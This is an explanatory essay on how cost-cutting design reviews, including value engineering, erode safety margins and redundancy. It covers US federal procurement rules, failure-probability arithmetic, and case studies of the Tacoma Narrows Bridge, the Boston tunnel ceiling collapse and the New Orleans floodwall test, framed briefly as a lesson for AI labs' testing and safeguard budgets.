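# How cost-cutting design reviews erode safety margins and what this means for AI labs

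## Value engineering, safety margins and redundancy

Value engineering is a structured review meant to remove unnecessary cost, by delivering either the same function for less money or more function for the same money. Engineers use it on bridges, buildings, weapons and manufactured parts, and US law requires every federal agency to have procedures for it.

A safety margin is the amount by which a system's capacity exceeds the load its designers expect. Redundancy means spare parts, paths or checks that keep a system safe when one fails. Neither has a visible effect on an ordinary day, so both can look like waste to a reviewer trying to cut costs. In several well-documented public works and defence programmes, cost cuts removed protection that people later needed. AI companies now make comparable choices about how much testing, how many safeguards and how much outside review to pay for.

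### How the method works

Lawrence Miles, an engineer in General Electric's purchasing department, developed value engineering in the 1940s. Wartime shortages had forced the company to buy substitutes for scarce materials and parts, and some were cheaper and no worse. Miles wanted to find such substitutes deliberately. He asked what a part was for and what else would do the job, rather than the usual question of how to make the same part for less. General Electric called the method value analysis, and the US Navy's Bureau of Ships adopted it in 1954 as value engineering.

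*Circular No. A-131* (2013), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, is the federal government's standing guidance on value engineering and divides a study into six phases. A team from several disciplines first gathers information about the project and its constraints. It then analyses the project's functions and looks for mismatches with what the customer needs. Next, the team brainstorms, focusing on the most expensive items. It ranks the ideas, develops the best into alternatives with estimated savings, and presents these to the people responsible. In the last phase, the agency builds the chosen alternatives into the project. Agencies may shorten or drop phases to suit a project's cost, complexity or schedule.

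The second phase is the most important. The team usually states each function as a verb and a noun, such as "support weight" or "move water", and the wording determines what counts as spare. A pumping station's second pump is spare if the station's function is to move water, but necessary if the function is to move water while one pump is under repair.

OMB's definition of value engineering includes a safety test. The team looks for the option that costs least over the system's whole life and still does the essential job, but the result has to meet "required levels of performance, reliability, quality, or safety". This test protects only the margins that a code or specification requires. If an earlier designer added extra margin out of caution, a diligent team may treat it as available to cut.

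Value engineering differs from plain cost cutting, which starts from a sum of money to remove, such as a tenth of every department's budget, and accepts whatever loss of function follows. A value engineering team might replace a custom-made bearing with a standard one of the same rating, and can even recommend spending more at the start if that lowers the cost over the system's life. Schedule pressure differs from both because the fixed quantity is a date, and people skip tests and inspections to meet it, sometimes at greater expense.

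In practice the three overlap. OMB wants teams to consider speed of execution, among other things, when they brainstorm, and a budget holder who has already decided on a cut can commission a study to find it. We therefore learn little from a review's label. The same questions about what was removed and who checked the change apply to the 1995 value engineering study of a Boston tunnel ceiling and to a plain budget cut.

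### Sharing the savings

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, a firm that already holds a contract may submit its own value engineering change proposal. This gives builders a sensible incentive to point out over-specified parts. They would otherwise have little reason to do so, since the contract price would fall along with the cost.

A contractor that proposes a cost-saving change keeps part of the saving. Under the standard building clause, *52.248-3 Value Engineering-Construction* (2025), the government takes 45% of the saving on a fixed-price contract and the contractor takes 55%. A change that saves $1 million, at no cost to the government, earns the contractor $550,000. The contractor's share is lower for supplies and services. On a fixed-price contract, the Department of Energy's *Part 48* (2025) sets it at 50% for a voluntary proposal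 and 25% where the contract requires a value engineering programme. The contracting officer may raise the voluntary share to 75%.

To qualify, a proposal must cut the cost "without impairing essential functions or characteristics". The contractor must describe the old and new requirements, justify any change in function and state the effect on performance. The supply clause also requires the contractor to submit any pertinent test data, but the construction clause does not. Neither clause requires the contractor to state how much margin remains after the change.

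The contracting officer, a purchasing official, then decides alone whether to accept the proposal. On a building site the resident engineer also receives it, but has no veto under the clause. The government's own costs, including any extra testing, are deducted from the savings before the split, so every dollar spent on testing reduces both parties' shares. The construction clause has no provision for recovering the contractor's share if the change later proves to have weakened the structure, though warranty or liability law might allow it. A careful officer with good engineers can work safely within these terms, but the terms leave it to the officer to be careful.

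### The federal rules in 2026

The U.S. Code's *Value engineering* section requires agencies to direct their analysis at performance, reliability, quality and safety as well as life-cycle cost. Qualified agency or contractor staff must do the analysis, but the section doesn't require them to be independent. Circular A-131 requires value engineering studies for new projects of $5 million or more unless a senior official grants a waiver. Federal News Network reported that the circular's 2013 revision ended the requirement for agencies' inspectors general to review value engineering every two years.

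The rule for highway projects is stricter about who sits on the team. The Federal Highway Administration's *Value Engineering Final Rule*, which implements Part 627 of Title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, calls for a team of "persons not involved in the project" to work during the concept and design phases. The team's recommendations must provide the needed functions "safely, reliably, efficiently, and at the lowest overall cost". States must commission a value engineering study for federally aided projects on the National Highway System that cost $50 million or more, or $40 million for bridges. Congress raised those thresholds from $25 million and $20 million in 2012. It also exempted design-build projects, in which one firm both designs and builds. Outsiders can see what insiders miss, but they can only recommend improvements and have no power to block a change.

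In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and agencies began using shorter replacement texts before formal rulemaking. The new Part 48, which governs value engineering by contractors, is about 70% shorter, according to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 48* (Koses, 2025), the memorandum that put it into effect at the General Services Administration on 3 November 2025. The older *48.101 General* described value engineering as an attempt to eliminate excess cost without impairing essential functions. The *FAR Overhaul* version omits that sentence and describes value engineering only as a technique by which contractors suggest "more economical methods".

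The function test survives in the contract clauses, which bind the parties and which the overhaul left untouched, so the loss is smaller than it looks. The removal of a section on processing proposals is less conspicuous but may matter more. Schwabe's *Part 48* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that this section directed officials to evaluate each proposal objectively and record their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The overhaul dropped it on the ground that the clauses cover what is required. On their face, though, the clauses require the contracting officer to explain a decision in writing only when rejecting a proposal. Under Circular A-131, agencies should likewise document why they waived a study or declined a recommendation, but they have no matching duty when they adopt one. General record-keeping rules and the new companion guide may fill this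 gap.

None of this is final. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the FAR Council proposed formal rules for 20 parts in June 2026 and 16 more in September, with a last set due before the end of the year. Part 48 is not on the June list in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), nor is it on the September list. Until the Council acts, agencies work from the shorter text.

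### What a margin is worth

Suppose a structure's capacity, the load it can carry, has a mean of 200 units and a standard deviation of 30, because materials and workmanship vary. The load it will meet has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Capacity and load are independent and normally distributed.

The structure fails when load exceeds capacity, so that the margin (capacity minus load) falls below zero. The margin is also normally distributed, with a mean of 200 − 100 = 100 and a standard deviation of √(30² + 20²), or about 36. Zero is 100 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of failure is about 0.3%.

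Now reviewers find that the structure is twice as strong as the average load requires, and they cut its mean capacity by 20%, to 160. The mean margin drops to 60, only about 1.7 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of failure rises roughly 17-fold, to about 5%.

| Mean capacity | Mean margin | Standard deviations above zero | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 140 | 3.9 | 0.005% |
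| 200 | 100 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 160 | 60 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 120 | 20 | 0.6 | 29% |

Each row shows a further cut of 40 units. The first cut adds about 0.25 percentage points to the risk, the second adds 4.5, and the third adds 24. A manager who made the first cut and saw no harm has therefore learned very little about the risk of the second.

Even after the weaker design is in use, experience is a poor guide to its safety. If ten structures are built to that design and each meets its own load once, the chance that all ten survive is still about 61%. A clean record is therefore more likely than not, and it would look like proof that the old design was wasteful.

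If failure would cost $100 million, the extra risk amounts to an expected loss of about $4.5 million, so the cut might still be justified if it saves more than that and no lives are at stake. But someone has to calculate the expected loss, and OMB's definition of life-cycle cost does not explicitly include it. The definition covers buying, owning, running, maintaining and disposing of a system.

A designer could also compensate for lower strength by knowing it more precisely. Keeping the risk at 0.3% with a mean capacity of 160 would require reducing the standard deviation of capacity from 30 to about 8 through tighter manufacture, inspection and proof testing. This is a large improvement, and it costs money. A review that cuts both strength and testing lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation, and both changes increase the risk.

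Real loads and strengths rarely follow a normal curve, especially at the extremes where failures happen, so the percentages are illustrations. The steepness is common to most realistic models.

### Redundancy and common causes

Suppose two safeguards can each prevent a hazard from causing an accident, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the hazard gets past both once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01), compared with once in 100 if there is only one safeguard.

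Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate protections fail at once, such as a flood that drowns both pumps or an error in a manual that both maintenance crews follow. Suppose each of two protections fails on 1% of occasions, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause then disables both protections on 0.1% of occasions. The remaining failures are independent, each with a probability of 0.9%, and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.0081%. In total, the protections fail together on about 0.108% of occasions, or about once in 900 instead of once in 10,000.

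Nearly all of the remaining risk now comes from the shared cause, so a third copy of the same protection would add little. If the copies failed independently, a third would bring the odds of failure to one in a million. With the shared cause present, it brings them to about one in 1,000. A reviewer who calls the third copy poor value is correct, but removing the second would raise the risk about ninefold.

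Cost reviews can also weaken redundancy without removing any equipment. If a review moves two pumps from separate power supplies to a shared one, the drawings still show two pumps, but losing that supply stops both. In the example, a joint failure became about eleven times as likely when one in ten failures was shared instead of none. The cheapest way to run two of anything is usually to have them share a supplier, a design, a power line or a crew, and each of those is a possible common cause of failure.

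The same arithmetic applies to people. A designer and a checker are two protections against a mistake in the design, but if both learned the same incomplete theory, they will miss the same mistakes.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge over an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. A cost-driven review of its design had removed most of the deck's stiffness. The review was not a value engineering study, because Miles had not yet devised the method.

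Clark Eldridge, a state bridge engineer, had designed a conventional deck with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated $11 million. The state needed federal help to build it, chiefly a grant from the Public Works Administration, which insisted that the state hire outside consultants. For the deck, the state hired Leon Moisseiff, one of the country's most respected suspension bridge designers and a consultant on the Golden Gate Bridge. Moisseiff replaced the open trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, and the estimate fell to $7 million.

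Moisseiff had good reasons by the standards of the day. The weight of the cables and deck helps a long suspension bridge resist distortion. When traffic pushes one part of the deck down, the cables change shape and their tension pulls it back towards level. Engineers using older methods ignored this effect and relied on the trusses for stiffness, but the newer deflection theory included it. In 1933 Moisseiff and a colleague, Frederick Lienhard, extended the theory to steady sideways wind and showed that the cables carry much of that load too. By those calculations, most of the 25-foot depth of Eldridge's trusses was unnecessary. Slender decks were also in fashion, and engineers liked their looks as well as their low price.

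Two engineers working for the bridge's funders had doubts about the design. Theodore Condron reviewed the plans for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal lender, while a change was still cheap. He noticed that the deck was only 39 feet wide on a main span of 2,800 feet, far narrower for its length than any comparable bridge, and suggested widening it to 52 feet. He then deferred to Moisseiff's theory and reputation. After the steel was up, David Glenn, the PWA's field engineer, reported faults in the design and refused to recommend that the agency accept the bridge. The PWA accepted it anyway. Neither engineer held technical authority, the sole power to approve a departure from a safety requirement. They also had no requirement to invoke, because no bridge code dealt with a deck's motion in wind.

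The wind on the last morning blew at about 42 miles an hour. A steady wind of that speed presses on a flat surface with about 4.5 pounds per square foot, a small fraction of the sideways load Moisseiff had calculated in the design. The bridge had plenty of margin against that load, but it failed by twisting. As the deck tilted, the air flowing round its solid sides pushed it further in the direction it was already moving, so each twist took energy from the wind and the next was larger, an effect engineers now call flutter. Deep trusses would have resisted the twisting, and their open sides would have let much of the wind through. Eldridge had chosen them to make the deck stiff enough for traffic, but they would also have protected the bridge against a danger that nobody on the project had modelled.

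The earlier arithmetic omits this part of a margin's value. Suppose a cheaper design and a stronger one each have a 0.3% chance of failing under known loads, but there is also a 2% chance of an unmodelled load that only the stronger one would survive. The cheaper design's true risk is then about 2.3%, nearly eight times the calculated figure. No one can reliably estimate the chance of an unmodelled load in advance, so reviewers can easily count it as zero. The extra margin also has to be of the right kind, since more resistance to a sideways push would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

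Engineers in 1938 had evidence that wind could destroy suspension bridges. It had wrecked several in the nineteenth century, including the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 and the Wheeling Bridge over the Ohio River in 1854. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had insisted on stiffness for that reason. Later bridge designers had largely disregarded this lesson because the old bridges were light and the new ones were heavy. Aircraft engineers already understood flutter in wings, but bridge designers had not applied their work to decks. Other slender bridges of the late 1930s, including New York's Bronx-Whitestone, moved noticeably in the wind, and their engineers treated the movement as a nuisance to damp out.

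The warning was even clearer at Tacoma, where the deck rose and fell in light winds even during construction. The state tried tie-down cables and hired Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington to test models. Days before the collapse, he recommended cutting holes in the girders or fitting deflectors to smooth the airflow. Engineers were looking for a way to reduce the motion, but they did not understand that it could destroy the bridge.

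Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff reached a similar view in their 1941 report to the Federal Works Agency, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. They found that the design met accepted practice for steady loads and traced the collapse to the deck's extreme flexibility under wind forces that the profession did not understand. Ammann was not a detached judge, since he had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, but the finding fits the record. Moisseiff and Condron were two checks on the design, and both relied on a theory that left out these wind forces.

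The $4 million saving was one cause of the bridge's collapse, since a deck with 25-foot open trusses would very probably have stood. But shallow decks also suited the engineering theory and taste of the time, and Moisseiff might have designed one even for a richer client. The replacement, which the state opened in 1950 after wind-tunnel tests on models, had open trusses 33 feet deep.

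## The Boston tunnel ceiling, 1995 to 2006

The Tacoma redesign predated value engineering. In Boston, a formal value engineering study in 1995 recommended heavier, cheaper ceiling panels for the city's new road tunnels. On 10 July 2006, part of the heavier ceiling fell on a car and killed a passenger, Milena Del Valle. The fullest account is *Ceiling Collapse in the Interstate 90 Connector Tunnel* (2007), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

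The tunnels were part of the Central Artery/Tunnel project, or "Big Dig", which put Boston's elevated motorway underground and extended Interstate 90 beneath the harbour to the airport. The state had planned to finish in 1998 for $2.6 billion, but the work lasted until 2006 and cost more than $14 billion. The state highway department, MassHighway, and later the Massachusetts Turnpike Authority were in charge. Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff, a joint venture of two engineering firms, managed the designers and builders day to day on their behalf.

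### The first ceiling

The Ted Williams Tunnel, under the harbour, opened in December 1995. Fans drew exhaust fumes through a duct above its suspended ceiling. The ceiling panels were two inches of lightweight concrete cased in enamelled steel. Each square foot weighed about 28 pounds and cost about $50. The tunnel's designers had put nothing in the roof to hang a ceiling from, so workers drilled into the concrete and glued in about 24,400 steel anchors with epoxy.

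The contract required the builder to find the roof's steel reinforcing bars by x-ray and drill between them, but no equipment could locate the bars reliably, and crews hit steel in about half their attempts. In pull tests, between 8% and 16% of the first anchors failed. *A Review of the Central Artery/Tunnel Project's Use of Anchor Bolts* (1998), by the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, gives the normal rate as about 1%. Many panels also had to fit one exact spot in the tunnel, which slowed the work further. The contract for the tunnel's finishes, which covered the ceiling, wall tiles, lighting and road surface, grew from $49.5 million to $78.2 million. The two changes that the Inspector General examined, for drilling and anchor tests, account for only $850,000 of the increase.

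### Four options

In February 1995 the Federal Highway Administration, the project's main funder, convened a value engineering team to find cheaper finishes for the remaining tunnels. The team's March report described four ceiling designs.

| Option | Design | Pounds per square foot | Cost per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enamelled panels on a close grid of hangers (the existing design) | 30 | about $50 |
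| I | The same panels without the enamelled facing | 35 | $44.69 |
| II | Precast concrete panels resting on steel beams 12 feet apart | 50 | $34.55 |
| III | Concrete cast in place on the same kind of beams | 50 | $46.23 |

The team recommended Option II. Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff agreed "on the basis of maximum cost containment" and projected a saving of $65 million across the whole project. MassHighway and the Turnpike Authority approved the change, which took effect in June. Before the team reported, the funders had asked Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff to speed up its own list of savings, which included plain precast panels, so the team may have been confirming a decision already under way.

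The extra weight had an engineering use. In the Ted Williams Tunnel, the fans could suck the panels upwards with more force than the panels weighed, so the hangers had to hold the ceiling down as well as up. Heavier panels would stay down under their own weight, so simple rods could carry them.

The four options specified panels and beams but not how to fix them to the roof. This did no harm in most of the later tunnels. The Interstate 93 tunnel had steel roof girders that welders could attach studs to. For the Interstate 90 connector, MassHighway ordered steel channels cast into the concrete to avoid repeating the drilling. The exception was the D Street portal, a 200-foot stretch beside the entrance to the Ted Williams Tunnel. Its roof, finished in 1993, had neither girders nor channels.

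### How the ceiling hung at D Street

Gannett Fleming, the engineering firm that designed the connector's finishes, first planned to use undercut anchors at D Street. These metal fasteners expand into a widened pocket at the bottom of the hole and bear directly on the concrete. In January 1997, Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff told the firm not to use them because another contractor had had trouble installing them. Gannett Fleming raised the issue again in August, writing that glued anchors might keep only 20% to 40% of their strength if the concrete cracked, compared with 65% to 70% for undercut anchors, and that heat would weaken the glue. Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff did not change its decision, and Gannett Fleming specified glued anchors.

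The recorded reason for this decision was ease of installation, not price. The NTSB observed that Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff seemed to give little weight to the glued anchors in the Ted Williams Tunnel, which had been equally troublesome. Only Gannett Fleming objected to glue before the ceiling went up, and its reasons were unrelated to the eventual failure.

D Street became the only section of this ceiling design held solely by glued anchors. The module that later fell measured 30 by 40 feet. Its 15 concrete panels rested on four steel beams, and each beam hung from eight vertical rods. Each rod connected to a steel plate under the roof, and two or four anchors held each plate. Each anchor was a threaded steel rod five-eighths of an inch thick, glued about five inches into the roof's concrete. In all, 76 anchors carried about 77,000 pounds.

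The anchors' safety margin looked generous. Gannett Fleming calculated that no anchor would carry more than 2,600 pounds. It raised the figure to 4,000 to allow for cracks in the concrete, then applied a safety factor of 4, so an average anchor had to withstand 16,000 pounds. Powers Fasteners, which supplied the epoxy, listed a strength of 25,400 pounds in its catalogue, nearly ten times the calculated maximum load.

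The design also had to survive the loss of any one hanger. Federal engineers later checked this with a computer model. The highest load on any remaining anchor in the row that failed was 4,412 pounds with one plate missing and 14,946 pounds with three adjacent plates missing, both well under the catalogue strength.

Early press reports gave a different impression. Soon after the collapse, Jerome Connor, a structural engineer at MIT, told The Christian Science Monitor that the small number of bolts meant a very low margin of safety, but that it was too soon to draw conclusions. In November, News On 6's *Collapsed Big Dig ceiling had smaller safety margin* (2006) carried an Associated Press account of a leaked preliminary NTSB report. The account said that the builders had used half as many bolts as the original design called for, and that the ceiling had no backup support if the hangers failed.

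The NTSB did not repeat the claim about the bolts in its final report, and it found Gannett Fleming's load calculations sound. "No redundancy" was also too strong, given the rule about losing a hanger. But the D Street ceiling did lack a backup that most of the American tunnels that the NTSB surveyed have. In those tunnels, the ceiling panels extend into the side walls, which would hold them up if every hanger failed. At D Street, the struts between the ceiling and the wall only stopped the ceiling from moving sideways.

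The spare hangers protected the ceiling against one bad anchor but did little to protect it against bad glue, which could cause every anchor to fail.

### Creep

Epoxy is a polymer, made of long, chain-like molecules. Under a sudden pull, the chains have no time to move and the epoxy behaves like a hard solid. Under a constant pull, the chains gradually slide past one another and the material stretches, which engineers call creep. Links between the chains limit this movement, so a well-linked epoxy creeps a little and then stops. A poorly linked one may keep stretching until it cracks and fails. The NTSB compared the D Street epoxy to the glue on an adhesive label, which can hold so firmly against a sudden jerk that the paper tears, but gives way to a slow pull.

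Powers sold two versions of its epoxy, Standard Set and the quicker-hardening Fast Set. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested both for the NTSB and predicted that, under a constant load, an anchor's initial movement would double over ten years with Standard Set. With Fast Set, it would grow by a factor of 3.5 in a month and 14 in ten years. All the epoxy that chemists tested from the D Street roof matched Fast Set.

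Before the ceiling went up, an independent firm was supposed to pull every anchor with a force of 3,250 pounds for two minutes. The load was 25% more than the anchor would ever have to carry, so the test could expose a dirty hole or badly mixed epoxy. But two minutes is too short for creep to show, and Fast Set and Standard Set anchors performed almost alike in brief tests.

Experiments in the tunnel after the collapse showed that the short test was a poor guide to whether anchors would hold a sustained load. Federal engineers pulled 188 anchors out of the D Street roof with a steadily rising force, and on average they held until about 12,000 pounds, more than four times the maximum design load. The engineers then hung fixed weights from nine others that showed no sign of slipping. One came out after 84 hours under 2,000 pounds, and another after seven hours under 3,000 pounds, less than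 the load in the original test. The anchors that stayed in the roof were still moving when the trial ended.

The NTSB pointed out that a bigger safety factor would not have solved this, because the factor was applied to a strength measured over minutes. In the laboratory, new Fast Set anchors slipped significantly even under 1,000 pounds, about 4% of their catalogue strength. As at Tacoma, the engineers' wide margin against the load they had calculated gave no protection against a process they had not considered.

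### How the wrong epoxy passed review

Powers knew about the weakness. In 1995 and 1996 it had Fast Set tested for creep, and the epoxy failed at every temperature tried. The company's design manual still listed the same anchor strengths for both versions, with no mention of any difference in long-term performance.

Modern Continental, the builder, bought its epoxy through a distributor that then sold only Fast Set under its own label. The NTSB found no sign that anyone offered the builder a choice. Gannett Fleming's specification required an adhesive that would resist humidity and exhaust fumes, but did not require it to hold a load over time.

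Gannett Fleming rejected the builder's first three submissions on the anchors and asked for a building-code evaluation of the epoxy, which could have exposed the mistake. The draft evaluation it received in December 1999 restricted Fast Set to "short term loads such as those resulting from wind or earthquake forces". Gannett Fleming approved the anchors in February 2000 without asking which version the builder was using. By then the anchors that later failed had been in the roof for months, so a correct answer would have meant taking down a finished ceiling.

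Nobody else was in a position to catch the error. The project's laboratory tested steel, asphalt and concrete, but it accepted the epoxy on the basis of the manufacturer's certificates. Buyers of the cladding for London's Grenfell Tower later relied on certificates in a similar way, and those were misleading. The Federal Highway Administration had to approve every design, and it usually had six to eight people assigned to the project. Its officials told the NTSB that they lacked the time, staff and expertise to "review every detail of every design" and relied heavily on Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff. The agency had also convened the 1995 study, so it was reviewing a saving it had asked for.

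The epoxy itself was not a cost cut, because the right version, Standard Set, was slightly cheaper than Fast Set. At the prices the NTSB found after the accident, a large cartridge cost $46 for Fast Set and $44 for Standard Set, and each was enough for about 30 anchors. Wald (2007), in *Collapse of Big Dig Ceiling in Boston Is Tied to Glue*, quoted an NTSB board member, Deborah Hersman, as saying that "about $1.50 per anchor" had brought the ceiling down. That is roughly the whole price of the glue in one anchor. Powers told Wald that it had supplied Standard Set for the ceiling as ordered and that the builders might have used Fast Set they had on hand for another part of the project. The NTSB found invoices for Fast Set and none for Standard Set.

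### Slipping anchors, 1999 to 2006

The first anchors began to slip within weeks. On 9 September 1999 a worker in the D Street carpool tunnel noticed that at least one hanger plate had dropped about a sixteenth of an inch from the roof. By early October the worst had dropped half an inch. Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff suspected poor installation because an anchor that came out in a test had dust on it and too little epoxy around it. Powers sent representatives, who suggested that workers had overtightened the nuts. On 17 November, while the companies were still arguing over the cause, crews hung the module that later collapsed.

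In December the design manager at Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff wrote that the repair plan did not say why the anchors had failed or how the repair would prevent more failures. A structural engineer there agreed that an explanation was "glaringly absent". The companies went ahead anyway. They replaced the slipped anchors with new ones in the same epoxy and raised the test load to 6,350 pounds, after some negotiation over who would pay for the retests. The new test was just as short as the first, so it had the same flaw.

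In December 2001 a Modern Continental inspector found more anchors pulling away elsewhere in the connector. All had passed the 6,350-pound test months earlier. This was strong evidence that the test did not predict whether an anchor would hold, but the companies replaced the anchors, tested the new ones and took no further action. Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff completed a manual for inspecting the tunnels in November 2003, but the Turnpike Authority had not begun to use it by July 2006. Officials said the manual was under review, staff needed training and the authority still had to build a database. The NTSB concluded that even a cursory look above the ceiling would have shown the danger.

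At about 11 p.m. on 10 July 2006, all 20 anchors along one beam pulled out. At least 13 had probably slipped well before that night, one by as much as four of its five inches, and as each slipped, more of its load shifted to the anchors beside it. The beam fell and brought down ten panels, about 26 tons of concrete and steel. Del Valle's husband, who was driving, escaped with minor injuries.

Investigators then measured the 634 anchors left in the D Street roofs and found that 161 had slipped, about one in four. Several other modules were close to falling.

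### What the heavier panels contributed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was an epoxy with poor creep resistance. It faulted Gannett Fleming and Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff for overlooking creep, and Powers for providing incomplete and misleading information. It also cited the failure to follow up on the 1999 slippage and the lack of inspections. It did not include the 1995 study or the weight of the panels in that finding. "The design is reasonable, it's the epoxy that's the issue," said Bruce Magladry, the NTSB's head of highway safety, in WBUR's *Epoxy To Blame for Ceiling Collapse* (2007).

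Much of the evidence supports Magladry. The same heavy panels hung from steel in the Interstate 93 tunnel and most of the connector, and the NTSB reported no collapse there. Ceilings in New York's Lincoln and Holland tunnels weigh 70 pounds per square foot or more, though the tunnel walls help support them. The heavier panels also did not raise the maximum load on each anchor. The anchors in the Ted Williams Tunnel had a design maximum of 2,550 to 2,950 pounds, about the same as at D Street, because the hangers were arranged differently and the figure included temporary loads.

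Creep, though, depends more on the constant part of the load than on the maximum. At D Street the constant part was about 1,800 pounds per anchor, and each anchor held up 30 square feet of ceiling. Panels of 30 pounds per square foot on the same hangers would have reduced it to about 1,200 pounds. Federal tests found that Fast Set crept roughly in proportion to the load in this range, so the anchors would still have slipped, but might have done so about a third more slowly. Lighter panels would probably have delayed the collapse, which would have helped only if somebody inspected the ceiling in time. They would also have put about 14 tons of concrete above the car instead of 24.

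The Ted Williams Tunnel offers a partial comparison, since its lighter ceiling also hung from glued anchors. WBUR's *three more loose bolts found in ted williams tunnel* (2006) reported two weeks after the collapse that some of those anchors had slipped too. But the ceiling had stayed up for more than ten years. In Insurance Journal's *Design Makes Big Dig Ceiling Inspections Difficult* (2008), Gary Klein, the engineer leading a safety review, judged that redundancy in the design made the bolts there safe. Because that tunnel had both lighter panels and different epoxies, its record cannot separate the effect of the weight from that of the glue.

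The heavier ceiling therefore contributed to the collapse but was not the main cause, since it would very probably have stood with Standard Set epoxy. The study's saving was sound wherever the roof contained steel, but the project's managers then applied it to the one short stretch where the roof had none. The two ceilings differed in price by about $18,500 on the module that fell.

Value engineering also produced a proposal that might have helped. In January 1999 Modern Continental suggested metal panels weighing less than 10 pounds per square foot, a fifth the weight of the concrete ones, and estimated that they would save $4 million. Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff reasonably asked for structural calculations, prototype tests and a lifetime cost estimate. The panel maker withdrew in March, complaining of slow responses, and Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff closed the matter partly because the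 concrete panels were already on order.

After the accident, engineers asked what the D Street ceiling was for. It formed the ventilation duct, but the portal did not need one because it was so short and so close to the open air. The state removed the rest of the ceiling and never replaced it.

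## The New Orleans canal floodwalls, 1985 to 2005

The Boston anchors passed a test that was too short to show how they would fail. In 1985 the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds most federal flood defences, ran a much longer test in Louisiana to see whether it could save money by using shorter steel piles in its floodwalls. The Corps decided that it could and made the result a design rule. On 29 August 2005, during Hurricane Katrina, floodwalls designed under that rule broke in three places along two New Orleans canals before the water reached the height they were meant to hold.

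The canal walls were part of a hurricane protection project that Congress authorised in 1965. Its estimated cost had grown from $80 million to more than $700 million by 2005, and local bodies had to pay 30% of it. *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008) is the most complete account of the project's decisions. The Corps hired Woolley and Shabman, both water policy specialists, after Katrina to trace how the walls came to be built as they were.

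### I-walls and T-walls

The 17th Street, Orleans Avenue and London Avenue canals carry rainwater from pumping stations inside the city to Lake Pontchartrain. A hurricane can push lake water back into them. Houses stood too close to the canals for wider earth levees, so the Corps built floodwalls on top of the existing levees.

An I-wall is a row of interlocking steel sheets, called sheet piles, driven through the levee into the ground and capped with concrete. Like a fence post, it stays up only because the soil holds its buried part in place. A T-wall is a concrete wall shaped like an upside-down T, with a broad base that sits on several piles to keep it from tipping. I-walls cost about a third as much as T-walls, according to Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015), *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee Board*. The Corps used I-walls along most of the canals.

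A deeper pile is held by more soil and makes seeping water take a longer path under the wall, but it also costs more. In 1984 the Corps expected to spend over $100 million on I-walls in the region within a few years, so its engineers had good reason to ask how deep the piles needed to go.

How deep a floodwall's sheet piles must go depends partly on how long the water stays high. Clay loaded quickly has no time to drain, so its strength differs from that of clay loaded for weeks. Corps designers calculated the pile depth for both cases. The long-term case, for which the Corps required a safety factor of 1.5, usually called for the deeper pile. A river flood can last for weeks, but engineers expected a hurricane surge to last less than a day, and some suspected that designing hurricane walls for the long-term case wasted steel. Nobody had measured an I-wall under a full flood load, so the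 Corps built a test wall and flooded it.

### The E-99 test

The test took its name from a levee contract near Morgan City, west of New Orleans. Jackson (1988) described the test in *E-99 Sheet Pile Wall Field Load Test Report*, written for the Corps' Lower Mississippi Valley Division, the regional office that oversaw the New Orleans District.

In May 1985 crews drove a 200-foot-long wall of steel piles into soft clay that the Corps considered close to the worst in the district. The piles went 23 feet into the ground. The normal rule would have required them to go 44 feet deep to hold back 8 feet of water in that soil. The crews enclosed the space on one side of the wall so they could fill it with water. To reduce leaks through the joints between the piles, they hung a plastic sheet against that side and buried its lower edge. Instruments on four of the piles measured how far they leaned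 and the strain in the steel.

The engineers began filling the enclosure on 15 July. They raised the water in steps to about 4, 6, 7 and 8 feet, and the wall leaned away from it. At each level the movement slowed and almost stopped after about two weeks. With 8 feet of water, the tops of the piles had moved between 4 and 8 inches, while the steel carried no more than about half its allowable stress. But once the water rose above 6 feet, the wall would no longer spring back fully, and Jackson wrote that failure "may have been imminent" as the water approached and passed 8 feet. On 9 September a seal leaked and the enclosure emptied within hours.

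All the test piles went to the same depth, so the finding about deeper piles came from a computer model, not directly from the test. Before the test, the model had predicted about twice as much lean as one of the piles showed with 7 feet of water. The engineers adjusted the model's soil stiffness until its predictions matched the measurements, then ran it for piles of different depths. It predicted that, with 7 feet of water, driving piles deeper than 28 feet would hardly reduce the lean.

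When an I-wall leans, it can pull away from the soil on its wet side and leave a narrow gap. Rogers and colleagues believe that such a gap opened at E-99 and that the plastic sheet, which they call a tarpaulin, hid it from the engineers. This is a later reconstruction, and they wrote that the misreading "apparently" happened this way. Jackson's account of the test does not mention a gap, but a wall that leaned several inches very probably did separate from the soil. The sheet may also have kept some water out of the gap, in which case the test wall carried a lighter load than a wall without the sheet would have.

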